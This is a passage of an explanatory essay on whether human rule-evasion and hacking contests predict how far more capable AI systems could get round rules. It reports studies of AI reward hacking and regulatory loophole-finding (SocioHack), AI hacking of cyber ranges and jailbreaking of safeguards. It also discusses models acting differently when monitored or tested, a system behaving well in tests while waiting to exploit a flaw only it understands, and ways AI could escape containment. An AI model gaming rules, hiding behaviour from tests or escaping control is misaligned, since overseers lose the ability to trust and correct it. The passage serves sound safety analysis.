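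AI systems were finding loopholes well before today's language models existed. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes a program that learned to play the 1980s video game Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. After finishing the first level, the program hopped about seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game failed to move on, the cubes started blinking, and the score climbed to almost a million. The program had learned by trying random variations of its own settings and favouring those that scored well, so it didn't need to understand the game or have read about it. Language models start with far more knowledge, including a great deal about how people have bent rules.

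### Rediscovering loopholes in real regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the loopholes a language model found with those people had found. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 rebuilt from real regulations on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy, drug patents and airline tickets. People had found loopholes in all 32, and the authorities had later amended the rules. The researchers removed these amendments, or patches, and kept them as an answer key.

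The loophole seeker was a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It could see the rules and how many points each outcome was worth, and its task was to score as highly as possible. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. Training on each rule system ran for ten rounds:

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acts as a simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and awards points. The first model can't see the list or the formulas for the consequences.
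3. A plan that breaks a rule gets no reward. Any other plan gets a reward of *R* = η + *q*, where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and *q* is the plan's rank within the round on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards, and less likely to write plans like the others.
5. Each plan that exploited a loophole becomes a new patch, which joins the rules for the next round.

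A plan that sets a new record earns 2, while the lowest-ranked permissible plan in a round may earn only 0.5. Repeating a successful trick earns nothing because the rules now forbid it, so the model has to keep looking for new ones, like an adaptive attacker facing a designer who fixes every flaw immediately.

On the real regulations, the model's plans matched 61.25% of the historical patches, meaning they exploited the loopholes those patches had closed. Of all its plans, including near-duplicates, 90.85% matched at least one patch. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the remaining plans matched none. Four other open models trained the same way matched 46% to 52% of the patches.

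These models find many of the same loopholes that people found, but 61.25% probably overstates the number of separate discoveries. The first successful plan for each regulation matched 44% of the patches on average. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten patches because it combined several tricks in a single paragraph. In a separate run ten times as long, everything the model found for airline tickets matched only seven. Broad plans also raise the 90.85% figure, since a plan needs to match only one patch to count.

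Another AI model decided which plans matched which patches. Its verdicts agreed with human ones on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The two people who first labelled those pairs agreed on only 83, so even people can find it hard to tell whether two loopholes are the same.

The plans that matched nothing in the answer key could be loopholes that no regulator has noticed, or they could fail in practice. Liu and colleagues caution that somebody needs to check whether such plans are feasible before counting them as discoveries. The answer key contains only loopholes that regulators noticed and closed, so a loophole that tax advisers have used quietly for decades would count as new.

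### Did the model find loopholes in the order people did?

Liu and colleagues compared the order of the model's discoveries with the history of the law for one set of rules, which governs competition between brand-name drugs and cheaper generic copies. The model first found a way to delay generics with repeated lawsuits, a tactic Congress restricted in 2003. It then found deals in which a brand-name company pays a rival to stay off the market, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 could be challenged. Later it found ways to extend protection by making minor changes to a drug. These remained legal in 2026, though bills before Congress would limit them.

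The match could be chance, since three events in a random order would come out this way one time in six. The researchers call the pattern a tendency, not a guarantee, and their detailed evidence for it comes from this one case. The orders could also match without the model thinking like a person. Lawmakers have most reason to close the costliest loopholes first, and training rewards the model for finding the highest-scoring ones, so both would tend to start with the biggest.

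### Had the model read about the loopholes?

The researchers collected the historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, and a language model could have read the same material. The model could also find many of the loopholes before the researchers trained it. 60 plans sampled from it at that stage, the same number as in training, matched 53.75% of the historical patches, and training added only 7.5 percentage points.

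Liu and colleagues used 40 invented rule systems to test whether the model needed to recognise the regulations. A language model wrote 20 of them in realistic settings, each built around one or two known types of loophole. People then checked that the planted loopholes were hard to spot and that nothing referred to a real event. A language model created the other 20 by moving the same rules to fictional worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, without changing the scoring or the consequences of any action.

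| Method, with 60 plans for each rule system | Real regulations | Invented, realistic | Invented, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling plans from the untrained model | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Asking again after each patch, without training | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training on the rewards | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

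The percentages are the shares of known patches that the plans matched. The trained model matched about 52% both when the rules were set in an invented but realistic school or agency and when they were set in a fictional world, so it did not need to have read about a particular regulation. The untrained model did better in the fictional world. If success depended on recognising real institutions, both models would have done worse there.

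The model may still have remembered the types of loophole, which the researchers took from published work on how organisations go wrong. One example is a school that raises its graduation rate by pushing out weak pupils. Turning the school into a magical academy disguises it but doesn't change the trick. Human tax advisers also rely on tricks learned from earlier cases, so the model's possible reliance on memory isn't a reason to dismiss the result. But it means the experiment can't show whether the model would invent a kind of loophole that nobody has described.

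Training doesn't explain the model's success in the fictional worlds either, since sampling from the untrained model did better there, with 60.60%. Each invented system's weaknesses were concentrated around one planted loophole, whereas the real regulations had several interacting loopholes. Training seems to help most when there is more to find after the first loophole closes. The higher score on real regulations could therefore reflect this difference in structure as well as memory.

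About a third of the trained model's plans in the invented settings matched none of the planted loopholes. Some of these plans may have been unworkable, and others may have used flaws that the people and models who built the settings had not noticed. Some players in HackerOne's contest also used flaws that its builders had missed.

According to Bridgers and colleagues, people who exploit loopholes understand what the speaker wants. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues asked their model to review the loopholes it had found, it identified only 37% of them as exploitative. The model often refused when asked to "hack this system" but almost never when asked to score points, even though its plans then also used loopholes. A safeguard based on detecting bad intentions could therefore miss a model that exploits loopholes while only trying to score well.

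### Does patching ever finish?

In five of the real rule systems, Liu and colleagues extended the contest from 10 rounds to 100.

| Rules | Different loopholes found | Patches by the end | Historical patches matched | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 80% | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 70% | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 30% | 0% |
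| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 70% | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 80% | 0% |

The number of loopholes kept growing, and the researchers concluded that loopholes and patches evolve together without stabilizing. Many patches banned the visible form of a trick but not its mechanism. In the expenses example, if an accountant forbids clerks to split a dinner across two receipts, they can still split it across three. The model's later plans often reused the old mechanism in language that sounded more compliant.

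However, the table also shows that the patches had some effect. In four of the five systems, none of the model's plans passed in the last round, and in the fifth only one in six did. The best scores also mostly came early, and the airline model never improved on its first round. A designer might reasonably accept that small loopholes will keep appearing after the large ones are closed. Patching may therefore still be useful, even though 100 rounds of it did not produce a complete set of rules.

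A language model also wrote the patches, and the experiment did not vary its skill. A better designer might have closed whole classes of loopholes, as builders in the programming contests did when they chose a language that prevents memory errors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the capability gap affects the outcome.

When Liu and colleagues multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole. It eventually found nearly as many of the historical loopholes as it had under the original penalties. The harsher penalties may have had little effect because a plan that stays within the letter of the rules often avoids them.

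### People and AI in hacking contests

SocioHack had no human contestants, so it can't show whether people given the same 60 attempts would have done better or worse. Hacking contests allow that comparison. At NeuroGrid, a capture-the-flag contest that Hack The Box ran in November 2025, human-only teams and teams using AI attempted the same 36 tasks. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times faster, but the only team to solve all 36 tasks was human-only, and the best AI team solved 32.

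AI apparently helped ordinary teams more than strong ones, perhaps by supplying knowledge that strong teams already had. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the difference could come from which teams chose to use it. Strong teams also had less room to improve, since there were only 36 tasks.

The human winners were unusual even among strong human teams. No AI team solved more than 32 tasks, so if the ratio of 1.69 compares the average number of tasks solved, the top human-only teams averaged at most 32 / 1.69 ≈ 19. The human winners solved almost twice that many. The result of comparing the best team on each side therefore depends heavily on whether one exceptional group enters.

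Later contests make it harder to separate people from AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent with its own account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Two teams completed every task in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The typical solve came 13.8 hours into the contest in 2026, down from 26 hours in 2024. Pogorelec notes that the tasks, the entrants and their tools had all changed, so the data can't show how much of this came from AI. The data do suggest that the strongest teams adopted AI fastest. To use recent contest results as evidence about human ability, researchers will have to find out which teams worked without AI.

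An AI competing on its own did less well at the July 2026 finals of Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul. It placed 18th in the general division, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). The finalists had qualified from a field of 3,333 people from 88 countries, and skill at combining several AI models helped decide who won. People working with AI therefore still outperformed this AI working alone, though newer models have since become much more capable.

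AI systems are also overtaking people at attacking AI safeguards. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model trained by attacking other models found more working attacks than human red-teamers did in similar scenarios.

### A network without a planted flaw

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its latest range avoids planted flaws, which make most capture-the-flag contests a poor test of designers.

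AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small and weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no way in built on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

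AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with a specialist security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, which is still high. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive said he had expected the range to last much longer.

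The models also had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. An attacker who spends 15 hours inside a closely monitored network risks discovery, and a defender who notices can change passwords or disconnect machines. The result is strong evidence that the models could find a route through a carefully built network, but it can't show how often they would have beaten a designer who was responding to the attack.

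The jump from no successes to complete success need not reflect an equally large jump in ability. If an attack takes 30 steps in a row and a single failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 4% of attempts (0.9³⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 74% of the time, and at 99.9% about 97%. Real attackers can retry failed steps, which makes the change less abrupt, but small improvements in reliability can still have a large effect on a long attack. Besides making fewer mistakes, the newer models, as Constantin reports, formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

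Tests on real products show less complete success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from FrontierCyber, which asks models to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Some of this could be chance, but it suggests that a task's official difficulty can be a poor guide to how hard an AI system will find it. Designers therefore can't count on AI finding all the easier flaws before the harder ones.

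### Flaws that experts had missed

Comparing an AI system's findings with known flaws can show that it finds the flaws people find. Testing whether it also finds flaws people miss requires systems that capable people have already examined.

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, so experts had good reason to look for weaknesses, and it survived two years of their review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64, for instance, makes an attack about 18 billion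 billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Sixty hours is short compared with two years, but nobody recorded how many hours the human reviewers spent, and they also had other schemes to examine. The researcher's part in the work also makes the model's contribution harder to judge. But specialists had been trying to find this weakness, unlike the code execution in *Super Mario Bros.*

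Other flaws last because people's tools can't reach them. *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes how Google used a language model to write new fuzzing programs, which test software with random input. One of these programs exposed a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that protected one of the cash machines in the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests. The flaw had probably been there for about 20 years, and Google said the existing test programs, which people had written, could not have found it. The flaw was minor, but statistical estimates from earlier searches would have left out flaws of this kind.

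OpenAI has since run a test that separates the model's ideas from those of its human supervisors. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra searched a web browser for flaws while human experts supervised it and checked its results. OpenAI forbade the experts to suggest ideas or direct the search. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Its first success took 29 hours, though the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release.

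A report by the consulting firm Booz Allen seems to point the other way. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, nine leading models all scored close to the maximum at finding a planted flaw. They all scored zero at finding a genuine one in a large, widely used piece of software, although one of them had analysed the faulty component correctly.

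These results can both be right, because finding a particular flaw is much harder than finding any flaw at all. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a seeker has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The seeker will fail a test for one chosen flaw 95% of the time, yet has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 100. OpenAI's browser test counted any flaw the model found, as an attacker would. Booz Allen's test, like SocioHack's answer key, measured whether AI found a flaw that somebody already knew about. A low score on such a test can mean that AI is a weak seeker, or that it is a strong one that finds different flaws.

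Designers can also search for any flaw, and they have access that outsiders lack. AISI staff spent two weeks using a range of leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several real ones.

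## What can human evaders tell us about superhuman ones?

No contest between people includes a seeker more capable than every person, so applying human results to such a seeker always means extrapolating. The argument for doing so makes two claims:

- There is a floor. If people can get round a set of rules, a more capable seeker with the same access can do so too, provided it makes the same effort.
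- There is no ceiling. If people can't get round the rules, a more capable seeker still might, because it may search where no person looks.

If both claims hold, designers should worry when human evaders succeed and take little reassurance when they fail. Both claims have exceptions, and some of them point to rules that would withstand any loophole seeker.

### What people can defeat

The floor rests on simple mathematics. Let *W* be the set of actions that a weaker seeker can think of and carry out, and *T* the same set for a stronger one. If *p*(*a*) is the chance that action *a* defeats the rules, and *T* includes everything in *W*, then

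max *p*(*a*) over *T* ≥ max *p*(*a*) over *W*

because extra options can't make the best option worse. Suppose a clerk knows three ways to inflate an expense claim, which work 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. A more talented clerk knows the same three and two others. If one of the others works 70% of the time, the best available chance rises to 70%. If both are useless, it stays at 40%.

The reasoning fails if the stronger seeker lacks some of the weaker one's options. A seeker can be more capable overall and still be worse at some things. At NeuroGrid, for example, the best human-only team beat every team that used AI. Caveon's undercover candidates carried their notes into the exam room, which software can't do without a robot or a human accomplice. Similarly, code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* took the knowledge of at least four people, and a seeker more capable than each of them might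 still not have matched the group.

A seeker may also leave a working option unused. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from their attacker models so that none would fail because it was unwilling. The floor therefore concerns only what a seeker is able to do.

Finally, an action that worked for one seeker may work less well for another. A company may watch an AI agent more closely than it watches an employee of 20 years, and it may have fixed a loophole since a person last used it.

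Human successes give the most reliable lower bound on what more capable seekers could do when the people who succeeded had little skill. If auditors with no special training really got forbidden items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, more skilled testers with the same access probably wouldn't do much worse. The success of one exceptional hacking team gives a lower bound only for seekers who hack at least as well.

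### Why human failure sets no ceiling

Statistics can put an upper limit on a success rate even when nobody succeeds. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 569,000 bounty attempts against Anthropic's third classifier design produced no universal jailbreak. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about five per million. But that limit applies only to similar attempts, and the outside experts who later broke the same design made different kinds of attempts.

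We also can't tell from failed attempts whether rules have no flaws or just flaws that are very hard to find. If an equally skilled seeker defeats a set of rules 1% of the time, then under the rating model a seeker rated 1,200 points higher would defeat them 91% of the time. But there is about a 37% chance that 100 attempts by equally skilled seekers would all fail, as they would if the rules were flawless.

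This matters in practice for cryptography. Most encryption relies on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and people trust it partly because experts have tried for a long time and failed. People lost that confidence in HAWK after an AI system helped find an attack that two years of expert review had missed. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems already in use. The agencies said these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that protect sensitive data online. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some of these methods.

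Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But a system that is safe today may not protect information that must stay secret for a long time. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade* (Sabin, 2026).

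If people have checked every possible way around the rules, or if whatever stopped them would stop anyone, then a superhuman evader would fail too. Showing that either condition holds requires a separate argument about the rules themselves, because a long record of failed attempts doesn't establish either one.

### How people differ from the seekers designers fear

Skill gaps between people can be large, and a chess grandmaster can be rated more than 1,500 points above a beginner. But experts usually write the most important rules, and nobody is far better than the best experts. Setting expert seekers against novice designers would create a large gap, but novices make elementary mistakes, and exploiting those would reveal little about how well careful rules resist a seeker who is better than the experts who wrote them.

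Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, describes a similar limit on human judges in Cold Takes' *Appendices*. Developers might train an AI system to be honest with third graders by having sixth graders judge it, then to be honest with sixth graders by having ninth graders judge it, and so on. Eventually they would run out of better-informed judges. A capable system would know this, and could learn to satisfy the best judges available rather than to be honest.

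People also share blind spots because they have similar senses, memories and often training. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, emphasises how limited human language is, though people rely on it for much of their thinking. If a flaw is hard to notice or describe in human terms, adding more people may not help much. Language models learn from human writing and probably inherit some of these blind spots, but they can also work directly with more code, measurements and other data than a person could read in a lifetime.

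More search time improves the odds of finding a loophole, even without extra skill. Suppose each hour of searching has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw. A person searching for 40 hours has about a 4% chance of finding it. If 5,000 copies of an AI system each search independently for one hour, the chance is over 99%. Copies with similar ideas would do less well, like the twenty clerks. Still, the students in the Chalmers pilot had largely stopped trying after five weeks, and experimenters can't make copies of the best students.

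Fear of punishment holds people back too, as supervised exams show. An AI system might not care about being shut down, or might care about it much more than a student cares about failing an exam. Human evidence on deterrence therefore can't show how much a threat would restrain an AI system.

Paid participants also differ from real evaders, so experiments can overestimate or underestimate how well real evaders would do. Caveon's testers, who had nothing to fear, were probably more successful than ordinary cheats, while OpenAI's remote workers may have given up sooner than a criminal would. People who already evade rules successfully also have little reason to volunteer.

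A capable system may also recognise when it is being tested. Models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The difference can also make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Explaining the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect explanations moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Correcting test results for a model's awareness of being tested is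 therefore difficult, because researchers need to know what purpose the model has inferred.

Cotra points out another limit on tests that tempt a system to misbehave. Testers can plant only opportunities they know how to build. If a system finds a security flaw using knowledge of computer hardware that it is confident no human has, it can infer that the flaw is unlikely to be a trap. It might therefore behave well in every test people can devise and still exploit the first flaw that only it understands.

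### Can anyone foresee a smarter seeker's options?

In the Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do.

Arbital's article uses Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to show how greater intelligence produces this effect. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making them, so a weaker player can't predict them all. By the same reasoning, to foresee everything a superhuman loophole seeker would try, a designer would have to be just as good at finding loopholes.

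A weaker player can still know a lot about how a game against a stronger one will go. A novice facing a top chess program can't foresee its moves but can confidently expect to lose. Yudkowsky adds that the novice also knows the program won't reach out and knock over the board. So whether people can contain an agent depends on the situation as well as on the agent's intelligence.

An agent is even harder to predict when it knows important facts that people don't. The companion article *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how a person in the twentieth might cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not think of air conditioning. Even with a complete blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity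 can drive a compressor.

This example partly supports the sceptics, because reviewing every plan in advance is a weak safeguard if the reviewers can't recognise a plan that will work. But it also complicates their case. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brains as people in the twentieth, and the twentieth century's advantage was a thousand years of accumulated knowledge, so strategies nobody can foresee don't require superhuman talent.

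Arbital notes that a program can surprise people despite being less competent than they are overall, if it searches a part of the problem that they find difficult. The program that scored nearly a million points in Q\*bert fits that description. So the fact that AI has surprised people is not, by itself, evidence about superhuman AI.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and treats the unpredictability of AI as an impossibility result. He relates it to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether any given program will show a particular kind of behavior. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because engineers can still prove that a particular program will behave in a certain way, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind.

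### Why closing one loophole may open another

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what happens when designers forbid bad actions one at a time. Suppose a system picks the plan with the highest score, *U*. The designer dislikes its choice and subtracts a penalty, *P*, from the score of plans of that kind, so the system now picks the plan with the highest *U* − *P*. In the expenses example, splitting a dinner across two receipts might score 100, splitting it across three might score 99, and an honest claim might score 60. If the accountant penalises only two receipts, the system will split the dinner across three instead of making an honest claim.

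Arbital's example is a system whose goal is to make people happy. Its programmers forbid it to give people heroin, so it considers other drugs. When they forbid those too, it considers paying others to give people the drugs, and then an advertising campaign to persuade people to take them. After each correction, it behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of something its programmers hadn't forbidden.

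According to Arbital, this is likely when the system keeps looking for other ways to reach the same goal, there are too many similar plans for the designer to list, and the designer can't specify exactly what a good result is. A chess program meets only the first two conditions. The rules define checkmate exactly, so its programmers don't need endless corrections to say what winning means.

Arbital considers people who obey the law a poor analogy for an algorithm, but notes that they too often respond to a blocked strategy by finding a similar one that is allowed. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed versions that stayed within the limits. When the government tightened the limits the next year, Nvidia designed another chip to fit them. The model in SocioHack also reused old tricks in new wording after patches. A reader's comment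 on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a much older example from AI, a program called Eurisko that devised strategies for a naval war game. After rule changes blocked some of its strategies, Eurisko found similar ones.

One commenter on Arbital's article agreed that adding penalties to an explicit goal would not work, so didn't expect reasonable developers to rely on it. Developers do now use broader methods, such as training models on general principles, but they also still patch. For example, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier aimed at a known jailbreak. The argument applies to these patches even if nobody builds a system like the one in Arbital's story.

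*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI system could learn the purpose behind a set of patches. After enough examples, it might infer an unwritten rule, such as not to imprison small children. Today's models can often make such inferences. But the experiments by Choi and colleagues showed that a system can understand a rule's purpose without having a motive to respect it.

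### Are people too much like mice?

Cotra's doubts extend to experiments in general. She imagines aliens with less advanced technology than ours who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years. They want to know whether the humans will conquer them, and the only animals from Earth they can study are mice. She thinks the aliens would learn little from the mice and would probably do better to reason from what they already believe.

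Cotra calls the comparison deliberately extreme, and she has more hope for experiments on small AI models, which can at least talk. When she wrote this in 2022, she thought models lacked the creativity and situational awareness such experiments would need. Today's models are much closer to the systems that worry her.

People are also much better stand-ins than mice because they can read a regulation, understand its purpose and look for a way round it. SocioHack shows that a language model finds many of the same loopholes as people do. The record of human evasion is a poor guide mainly where the seeker has something no person has, such as new scientific knowledge or thousands of identical copies.

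### Constraints that don't depend on outwitting anyone

The sceptical case is weakest where a rule would stop any seeker, however intelligent. The clearest examples come from mathematics. Suppose two people secretly flip a coin, and one later sends the other a yes-or-no answer. The sender writes the true answer if the coin landed heads and the opposite if it landed tails. Even a superhuman eavesdropper who reads "yes" learns nothing about the true answer, because that message was equally likely whichever answer was true.

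The proof assumes that the coin was fair, nobody else saw it, and the pair used the result only once. If the sender used the same flip for two answers, the eavesdropper could tell whether the answers matched. A seeker could also bribe the sender or hide a camera in the room. A proof covers only what it models. For instance, the computer-checked proof behind the Build It, Break It, Fix It website did not cover the scoring rules, where the organisers had left a loophole.

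Proof can also help people judge work they could not have done themselves. Cotra agrees that asking an AI system to justify its claims would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can be decisive and easy to check. In policy, economics and much of biology, judges must rely on softer evidence, which leaves far more room for persuasive but wrong arguments.

Physical limits also apply to every seeker. *Strong uncontainability* accepts that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals, because people understand the relevant chemistry very well. It also treats the absence of visitors from space as weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, since that absence would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

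But few of the acts designers want to prevent, such as copying a file or misleading an auditor, are physically impossible. Designers can make some acts much harder by physical means, for instance by disconnecting a computer from every network, but Arbital warns that a program might still use the machine's own circuits as a radio. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether anyone could reasonably be closer to 20% or 80% confident that a well-isolated system was contained.

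Some tasks also have a low skill ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategies can always draw, even against a perfect opponent. Nobody, not even a superintelligence, can do better than chance at guessing a random PIN. With four digits and three tries, that chance is 3 in 10,000.

Again, this holds only if the seeker stays within the game. *Real is rich* lists other ways to win at chess, including distracting the opponent, bribing the referee and moving pieces while nobody is looking. Similarly, someone who wants the PIN could watch its owner type it.

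Designers can lower the ceiling by deliberately shrinking the task. An AI system that may answer only yes or no can't manipulate its operator with a long argument. But it can still give a wrong answer, and the restriction makes it much less useful. Arbital recommends a less drastic version, in which designers list the kinds of action a system may take instead of those it may not. A new trick is then forbidden by default, unless the system can assemble it from permitted actions.

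Courts can respond differently because they don't have to foresee every loophole. Many countries have general anti-avoidance rules, which let an authority cancel the tax savings from an arrangement made mainly to avoid tax. Ullman could similarly have told his five-year-old that the child knew what he meant, instead of rewording the order to cover tables. Judging an act afterwards is often much easier than thinking of it beforehand, so a less capable judge can sometimes restrain a more capable loophole seeker.

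The judge still has to notice the act, understand its effect and intervene before the harm becomes permanent. A superhuman seeker could make each step harder. Like the tenth-century observer with the blueprint, the judge might see the whole plan without recognising its purpose. A judge who suspected something might still believe an innocent explanation from the seeker, since the judges in OpenAI's free-form debates could not reliably tell which side was honest. Cases can also take months or years, while an AI system can move on to a new scheme in minutes. Judging by purpose would probably work best for slow, visible and reversible acts.

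### Which findings carry over

The time human experts need to break a system can show that its safeguards have improved, but not that they would hold against a much faster seeker. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. A seeker working 100 times faster than these experts would need less than two minutes to do what takes them three hours.

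The 40-fold ratio may carry over better than the number of hours, but that isn't certain. A safeguard might take people longer to defeat because it forces them to do tedious work, which would hardly slow a machine. For the same reason, the safeguard that works better against people can be the worse one against a machine. A long and confusing rulebook may deter more people than a short one but give a tireless machine more loopholes to find.

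| Finding from human contests | How well it transfers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Very well | The flaw remains until the designer fixes it, though a seeker still needs the access and motive to use it |
| Where designers go wrong | Well, but incompletely | Vague wording and missing checks come from the designer, whoever the seeker is; other mistakes may be visible only to a stronger seeker |
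| Defeat rate | Fairly well, as a minimum | A stronger seeker should do at least as well with equal access, effort and motive, but human data can't show how much better |
| Time to failure | Poorly, and only as a maximum | A stronger seeker may work faster and run many copies at once |
| Sensitivity | Poorly | It describes the evasions people tried, and a stronger seeker can choose ones the safeguard misses |
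| Safety after survival | Very poorly, unless the rule would stop any seeker | People may have failed because the rule has no flaw, or because nobody looked in the right place |
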